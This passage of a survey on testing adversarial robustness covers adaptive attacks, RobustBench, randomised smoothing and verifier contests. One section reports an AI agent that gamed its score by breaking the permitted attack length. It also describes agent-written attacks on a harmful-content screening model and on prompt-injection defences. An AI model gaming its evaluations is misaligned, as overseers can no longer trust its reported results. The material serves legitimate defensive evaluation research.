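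Comparing white-box and black-box attacks would have revealed the problem with thermometer encoding. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples they had made for a different model.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeds. They also suggest running the same attack, as a control, on a similar model without the defence or on a defence that other researchers have already broken. If the attack fails there too, the problem is in the attack.

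The third check exposed a problem in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on classifiers for paper ballots. One attack left a classifier with 16% accuracy even with the pixel limit at its maximum. The researchers recognised this as masking and worked on improving a different attack, rather than concluding that the classifier was robust.

These checks can also support a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its true gradients but collapsed when the attacker approximated them, which is a sign of masking. Another kept most of its accuracy, and the attack with true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as expected when gradients aren't masked. But at twice the usual limit, an approximated gradient sometimes worked better, so this defence may also mask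 its gradients slightly.

Carlini and colleagues call the list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some useless defences to pass all of them. The paper on detecting adversarial examples with noise showed no obvious warning signs, partly because it reported so few results.

### Sabre and the wrong line of code

Reviewers can miss even glaring signs of a flawed evaluation. Sabre, a defence that filters an image before classifying it, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on small colour images from 29% to 11%.

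Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found two impossible results in the Sabre paper. Sabre's reported accuracy on a set of spoken commands was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one. Sabre also reportedly kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. That is enough to turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

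The cause was one line of the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to Sabre's filter. BPDA approximates gradients that are blocked, but the filter's gradient was usable. Replacing it with a much worse approximation weakened the attack. When Carlini removed the approximation and reran the original evaluation, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. Accuracy on colour images was also 0%.

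Sabre's developers told Carlini that by "adaptive" they had meant that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that testers run unchanged, did no better than PGD. They also said they had meant Sabre to withstand only the attacks in their paper. The corrected evaluation used the paper's own attack, so it refutes even this narrower claim.

The developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a tiny change to the attack:

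- One version added a rounding step with a hand-made gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples. BPDA was appropriate here, and adding it raised the attack's success rate to 100% on colour pictures.
- The next version rounded images completely, so the gradient was zero and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini ignored the rounding while constructing the attack, restored it for the final measurement and got 0%.
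- In the last version the rounding was gone, and PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%, worse than guessing.

It is unclear which code produced the published numbers. According to Carlini, the developers said at different times that their experiments included rounding and that they did not. The last version of the code cannot be the original, because it gives 100% accuracy in a test where the paper reports 93%. Another laboratory therefore can't reproduce the result, whether or not it is valid. A certifier would have to require a fixed copy of both the model and the test code.

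### Can a machine write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. If that were still true, a strong test would always depend on who performed it. But Nasr and colleagues observe that the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run some code. AI agents now write code too, so they may be able to automate some of these attacks.

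Carlini also gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and asked it to find a sign that the evaluation was flawed. It identified both impossible results, although the prompts directed it to the relevant passages. AutoAdvExBench measures the ability to break defences, which is much harder than finding errors in a paper.

The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler defences from a course that teaches people to attack them. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can alter them. It breaks a defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the altered images.

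Carlini, Rando and colleagues had their agent get each defence running, obtain a usable gradient, try a single-step attack and then extend it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in their March 2025 version, got 31 of the 51 running, obtained gradients for 22, managed a single-step attack on 13 and broke 11.

So it failed on more defences at the first stage, before robustness was tested, than at any later one. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. People also struggle to rebuild defences. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

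Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the final version, published that July. Several agents together broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two scored almost the same on the exercises.

These figures are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, since the models tested are now several generations old. Higher scores would also be hard to interpret, because some of the defences have published breaks that a model may have seen in training. Giving the 2025 agents the relevant attack paper did not help them much, but a better agent could make more use of it. A fair test of a new agent would use defences that nobody has broken yet.

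The newest results come from language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack methods and had them invent better ones within a fixed computing budget. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of test requests against a model that screens messages for harmful content, and the best agent-written method succeeded on 80%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas. But Tramèr and colleagues had also used only known tools to break the thirteen defences they tested, so novelty may not matter much.

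*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive tests of defences against prompt injection. Its attacks got through four of five defences that had held a fixed attack set close to zero success. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another such defence, tried AutoDojo with a different model and found that it hardly improved on the original attacks. *APEX* left that result out of its main stress tests because AutoDojo put so little pressure on the defence. This was the right decision, since reporting the failed attack would have made the defence look good.

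If an agent breaks an image classifier, it leaves behind a program and a set of altered pictures, so any laboratory can confirm the break in minutes. A failed attack is much harder to reproduce, because another laboratory would have to repeat the search with the same model, instructions and computing budget, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore treats the attacking model and its search budget as part of the measurement.

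Claudini gives early evidence of how much such searches vary. Two independent runs against the screening model produced very different algorithms, which succeeded on 30 and 32 of the same 40 requests (75% and 80%). The score may therefore be fairly repeatable even when the searches produce different algorithms, but two runs are too few to be sure.

In one of those runs, the agent also began to game its score once it ran out of real improvements, for instance by exceeding the permitted attack length. The gains disappeared on requests it hadn't trained on. A laboratory that lets an agent write its attacks therefore needs to keep some test cases hidden and check that the agent stayed within the threat model.

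Claudini proposes that any new defence should at least survive agent-written attacks. This seems a sensible requirement for a certifier to adopt because the attacks are inexpensive. In early 2025, an attempt on one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A defence that survives would still need to be tested by human experts.

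## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one standard test for image classifiers

The retests of 2018 and 2020 required expert work on each defence, and by late 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a test that anyone could run on an image classifier without adjusting it. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist tested their defences badly, and they blamed the need to choose new settings for every defence. The wrong step size for PGD, for example, weakens the attack and makes the defence look more robust than it is.

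Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks with fixed settings. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### How the four attacks work

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. If the limit is 8 brightness levels per pixel, the first step is 16 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range from 8 below the original to 8 above. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far, so the search begins widely and then refines the most promising result.

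The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the standard choice, which has a weakness. A classifier gives each class a score *z* and chooses the class with the highest score. It also converts the scores into probabilities *p*, and cross-entropy is −log *p_y*, where *y* is the correct class. Its gradient is:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

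Suppose the scores are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "frog". The probability of "cat" is about 95%, and the attack has a gradient to follow. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the classifier still gives each image the same label as before. But the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so every term in the gradient is zero and the attack stops.

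For the other version, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss ("logits" is another name for the scores):

$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{z_{\text{best wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, and the denominator is the highest score minus the third-highest. In the example, the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

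The choice of loss can greatly change a model's measured robustness. One published model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly and 79.7% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which would suggest near-perfect robustness. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss cut its accuracy to 41.2%. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries up to nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer, and succeeds if that alteration is within the limit. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it can still work when a defence masks gradients. AutoAttack runs each attack on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

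### More than 50 models retested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported, but the original evaluation had restarted PGD 180 times. They also tested randomised defences, using gradients averaged over 20 draws. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

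The retest changed which defences looked best. One defence from 2019 had reported 66.9% robust accuracy, about 20 points more than the original adversarial training method of 2018. Under AutoAttack its robust accuracy fell to 26.9%, below the 44.0% for adversarial training.

No single attack would have been enough to test every model reliably. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one model's accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

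For two networks, we can check AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy against a proven lower bound. Verifiers proved that a network for handwritten digits had at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack's estimate was 93.96%. For a network that classifies small colour images, RobustBench lists a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points for either network. However, developers trained both networks to make these proofs possible, and no such check exists for the top-ranked networks.

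### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels wide. An attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Other rankings use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a limit of 4/255. Separate rankings limit the overall size of the change to an image, or measure average accuracy under natural corruptions such as fog.

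To enter a defence, developers need a public paper and must give the maintainers the trained network to test for themselves. Most of the ranked networks are available to download, so another laboratory can repeat the measurement. The maintainers exclude three kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. Testers can often get around this with BPDA, but they have to adapt it to each defence.
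- Randomised classifiers. Averaging over many draws doesn't always defeat them, and their answer to the same image can change, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Calculating a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues say these restrictions may bias the ranking, but consider reliable numbers more important than accepting every defence. They promise to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence.

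Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the maintainers then record the lower accuracy in the "best known robust accuracy" column. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because that suggests gradient masking. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. AutoAttack reported a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced that to 7.4%.

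The most revealing corrections are to entries that add a component to a network already in the ranking. MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside a trained network, and the neural ODE entry adds a block based on differential equations. The table's figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, except for one row from its CIFAR-100 ranking.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
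|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to add between one and five points, and each gain disappeared when someone adapted the attack. The two smallest losses may be due to chance, but no evidence remains that the components help. The automatic warning did not flag the MeanSparse entries, so it is no substitute for an adaptive attack.

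The corrections also don't reach everyone who uses the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of the entries, still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its score as 75.28%.

### Scores since 2020

The leading robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a network published in 2024. Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry published after that year. For each date, the table gives the highest score on the current ranking among networks published by then.

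| Date of publication | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The record has therefore risen by less than eight points since October 2020, and the leading network still fails on more than a quarter of the images. All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they could show that the leading network fails a 75% requirement but not that it meets a 70% one.

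Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network on real images and 300 million synthetic ones. They also trained many smaller networks to predict how robustness grows with computing power. They expect robustness to level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

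They then asked why robustness should level off below 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their network on 2,629 of the 10,000 images, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original subject. Some had become convincing pictures of something else, such as a horse that people no longer recognised as one. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. The three people averaged about 90% on the full test, assuming they would have correctly classified every image the network got right.

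The raters were few and not independent, so 727 is a rough estimate, but it still undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. Correcting every score in the ranking would be laborious because AutoAttack produces different images for each network, and people would have to inspect them all.

Higher robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 entries were on average 12.0 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. RobustBench lists this accuracy but orders the entries by robust accuracy, so the ranking doesn't make the loss obvious. A company that rarely faces attackers might do better with a network near the bottom of the ranking.

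### Attacks that AutoAttack misses

Before RobustBench, developers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, so a higher score could mean either a better defence or a weaker test. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, largely solved this problem for networks that rely on adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, for example, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top-ranked model's score by only 0.01 points. But AutoAttack can badly misjudge the robustness of unusual defences.

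Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, set out to demonstrate this. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the cleaning network, very briefly. The cleaning network contained nothing that would normally block gradients. A system that chose at random among three such classifiers scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, far above the RobustBench record. When the researchers attacked the full system with adversarial examples made for the classifiers without the cleaning network, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

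That system would have been ineligible for RobustBench because it is randomised. The single-classifier version appears to meet the rules, and it scored 41.0% when its true robust accuracy was at most 15.2%. AutoAttack would have flagged it, since Square Attack alone brought the score down from 92.4%. People who use AutoAttack outside RobustBench have less protection. Boytsov and colleagues say that its warning about randomised models is easy to miss, and that its version for such models leaves out Square Attack.

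Developers have made the same mistake with a defence they seriously proposed. Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines a network's judgments of several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used known techniques to reduce this to 11% in a test on 100 images. The team, which included Croce and Hein, concluded that running off-the-shelf tools such as AutoAttack "is not sufficient".

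Zhang and colleagues also used a check that could reveal a weak attack before anyone finds a stronger one. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

The first version of their own attack also had a bug, which made changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. The team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program. Certifiers should ask for the same, because a faulty attack can make a sound defence look weak.

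These cases don't prove that developers tune their models to AutoAttack, but selection can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a team tries fifty designs and publishes the one that scores highest, the choice favours designs that AutoAttack is bad at attacking as well as designs that are robust. The MeanSparse and neural ODE corrections are what we would expect if this were happening. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks partly to prevent such overfitting, but they rely on volunteers to run them.

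### Alterations outside the limit

A network that withstands tiny pixel changes can be worse at handling other alterations. In an example from Croce and colleagues' instructions for using RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right 74.4% of the time in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks were right 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% of the time. But adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption they use.

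Attackers can also exploit such gaps. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) cites findings that leading networks were vulnerable to small shifts and rotations, and that training against one measure of pixel change can weaken a network against another. Talluri describes a broader test, MultiRobustBench, which subjected 16 models to nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends partly on the strengths tested, because any classifier will fail if the alterations are strong enough. Still, a score for one type of alteration doesn't measure robustness to the others.

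In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue that a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained simple detectors to recognise the patterns that attacks leave in an image. On CIFAR-10, one detector caught every picture AutoAttack had altered but missed 53% and 43% of those from two older attacks designed to make smaller changes. The researchers worry that such a strong test discourages work on defences that would be useful in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack left nearly all ordinary models with less than 10% accuracy, too little to tell them apart.

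The attacks in the detection experiment ignored the detector, so the result is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it appears. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it and the classifier together, as Tramèr and colleagues did with a similar defence. But Lorenz and colleagues are right that a classifier's score on its own may not predict how a complete system will do. In one real case, phishing sites evaded a visual model but were caught by other checks.

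The maintainers concede that robustness to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They argue that the test still gives researchers a clear problem on which to measure progress, and that it helps other research, such as work on making networks easier to interpret. They also found that networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on other collections of similar images.

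This is a good defence of RobustBench as a research tool, but a certifier needs more. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the alterations in a test should depend on what the system is for. A program that reads medical scans, for instance, may have to cope with different scanners and radiation doses. A single perturbation limit makes hundreds of classifiers comparable because it stays the same whatever they are used for.

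### Defences outside the ranking

The exclusions keep many misleading scores out of RobustBench, but they leave the excluded defences without a common test. One such defence, diffusion-based purification, cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it, using random noise at every cleaning step. Talluri reports that papers overstated its robustness because their authors calculated the gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When other researchers corrected both errors in 2025, the measured robustness collapsed.

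A developer can therefore avoid RobustBench's test just by adding some randomness. The maintainers answer that most defences that break their rules make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a proven guarantee, such as randomised smoothing, which uses random noise to obtain the proof.

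## Randomised smoothing: a proved guarantee and its limits

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to calculate a picture's certified radius, the distance within which an attacker's changes cannot alter that answer.

They measure distance as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes to pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could take one pixel value from black to full brightness, or change 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. RobustBench's best-known ranking instead limits the change to each pixel value separately.

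### From votes to a radius

For each picture, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Make 100 copies, add random noise to each and run an ordinary classifier on them. Note the most common label, say "cat". The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for "cat". Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because those votes picked the winner.
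3. From the count, calculate *p*, a cautious lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that the classifier would label "cat". Cohen and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.001, so *p* is too high at most once in 1,000 runs.
4. If *p* is above one half, return "cat" with the radius given by the formula below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

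Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound on the true share is 98.9%, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29. The certified radius is half of that, about 1.15. Other counts give these radii:

| Votes for "cat" out of 100,000 | Lower bound on the true share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

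The last row shows the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. Even if the classifier labelled every possible picture "cat", that many votes could not prove that the share was exactly 100%. The best lower bound on the share is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, which gives a radius of 1.91. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to 2.17. More noise also raises the limit, but makes the picture harder to recognise.

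To see why the formula holds, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and "cat" may lose votes. The tester knows nothing about the classifier except that "cat" had at least a share *p* before the move. Cohen and colleagues proved that, of all the classifiers consistent with this, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Its remaining share of votes for "cat" is:

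$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 1.0 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the vote, and a move of 1.145 leaves it with at least 50%. Any smaller move therefore keeps "cat" in the majority, whatever the network's internal structure. The proof doesn't involve gradients, so a better attack can't break the guarantee the way BPDA and EOT broke earlier defences. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote share alone.

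The guarantee has two qualifications. First, the error probability of 0.001 applies to each picture, so a tester who certifies 10,000 pictures should expect up to ten false certificates. Second, the proof concerns the result of an infinitely large vote, while a working product takes a finite sample and abstains if the result is too close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can push the vote close to 50% and make the product abstain much of the time, which matters if a missing answer is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

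### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs and reported these results, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
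| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Two earlier teams had proved guarantees for it, but their formulas gave smaller certified radii for the same votes.

The 49% is not comparable with RobustBench's ImageNet scores. RobustBench lets an attacker change each of an image's 150,528 values by up to 4/255, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 6.1. An attacker who spreads the certificate's budget of 0.5 evenly over the image can change each value by only a third of one brightness level. The certificate also covers some changes that RobustBench forbids, because it allows a few values to change by more than 4/255.

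Later work has raised certified accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit the best results at small radii to methods that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. They also address a trade-off in the original method. With little noise, a classifier can certify many images at small radii but none at large ones. Adding more noise lets it certify images at large radii but makes it misclassify more images.

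Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed model picks the level, and a second uses it to classify the image. The choice of level must itself be robust, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. The method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher than that of earlier methods that vary the noise. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

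Certification is still slow, because each image needs tens of thousands of network runs. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. Its method runs the network once, approximates how noise would affect the output, and draws the votes from that approximation.

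They offer a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. But the statistical bound covers only sampling error, and the votes now come from an approximation instead of the network. If the approximation is too optimistic, more votes won't correct it. Their certified accuracies therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside those of Cohen and colleagues unless a proof also bounds the approximation's error.

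### Exact and bound-based verifiers

Smoothing uses only the network's answers, whereas a verifier analyses the calculations inside the network. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no allowed alteration changes the answer or finds one that does. A bound-based verifier calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output those alterations could produce. If the whole range is on the correct side of the decision boundary, this proves that the answer cannot change. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, even if the network is robust.

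A tiny network shows the difference. Its input is a pixel that can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. Two neurons each copy the pixel's value, and the output is the first copy minus the second, plus 0.1. The network is safe as long as the output is positive, and it is always 0.1 because the copies cancel out. A crude bound-based verifier doesn't account for the copies being equal. It calculates that their difference could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so the output could be as low as −0.1, and it can't prove the network safe.

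The verifier can then cut the pixel's range into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation on each. Within a piece the copies can differ by at most 0.05, so the output is at least 0.05, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. It can become exact with enough pieces, but the number of pieces may double with every cut. The leading tools use better bounds, which account for how neurons depend on the same inputs. They usually split on the state of a neuron rather than the value of a pixel, but still run out of time on hard cases.

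Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs. The best evidence of progress since then comes from an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks containing 3,373 cases (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented hardware of equal cost.

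The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, but size was a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
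| Image classifiers trained for certification | Not listed | 60 | 63% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

Some of the 18 cases on the largest network let the attacker change only one pixel. The organisers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed the images that a simple method could already certify. The 94% therefore applies to a selected set of problems and doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a company's product.

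Classifiers trained for certification give a better idea of how much accuracy is given up for a proof. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The best network classified 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.5% safe. At the same limit, the top model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack. The 35.5% and 73.71% come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either. But a certifier who requires proof currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

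Across six such networks, the verifier could not settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within the limit of 1,000 seconds per case. These unsettled cases were only 5% of the total but took nearly 35 days of computing time.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 of these failures in total. An unfinished tool called Agate was responsible for 955, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark that its own team proposed and that contains counterexamples ordinary attacks struggle to find.

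Vibecheck came second. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it solved 3,108 cases with no recorded failures. The contest can't confirm that all of Vibecheck's proofs are right, because the organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a case. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample. But a false proof earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

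On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner managed 123. ACT may have found a better method for this type of network, but it also had ten failures on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers.

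SobolBox shows the weakness even more clearly, because it searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the contest credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

One fix is to make each verifier write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the contest. A certifier should want it sooner, because a checked proof can be relied on without trusting the tool that found it. In the meantime, benchmarks with known answers help. One of them, which turns logic puzzles into networks, half with a counterexample and half without, exposed errors in three tools.

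### Rounding errors

Even a correct algorithm can give a false certificate, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Researchers have exploited these rounding errors to construct counterexamples inside certified regions.

For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is exactly 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, so the result is 0. Subtracting first gives 1. A classifier that answers "dog" when the result is above 0.5 would give different labels on two machines that do these steps in different orders, and a proof based on exact arithmetic would be valid for only one of them.

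The contest used to deal with rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted range of alterations. So one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found such a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both results.

Since 2026, an altered input must stay exactly within the limit. The organisers run it through a fixed version of the software and check whether the network's output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the software and hardware.

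A certificate should therefore specify the software, number format and type of processor it applies to. A more thorough fix is for the verifier to allow for the largest possible rounding error, though this lowers certified accuracy somewhat. Smoothing needs similar care because its theorem assumes continuous noise, while a computer can draw only from a finite set of numbers.

### What the proof leaves out

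A valid proof may cover alterations that no attacker would make. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) consider a camera used to detect other aircraft. They argue that nobody in the surrounding airspace could systematically change large parts of its image. They would rather know that the camera works in all weather, but a verifier needs a requirement written as a formula, and this one is difficult or impossible to write that way.

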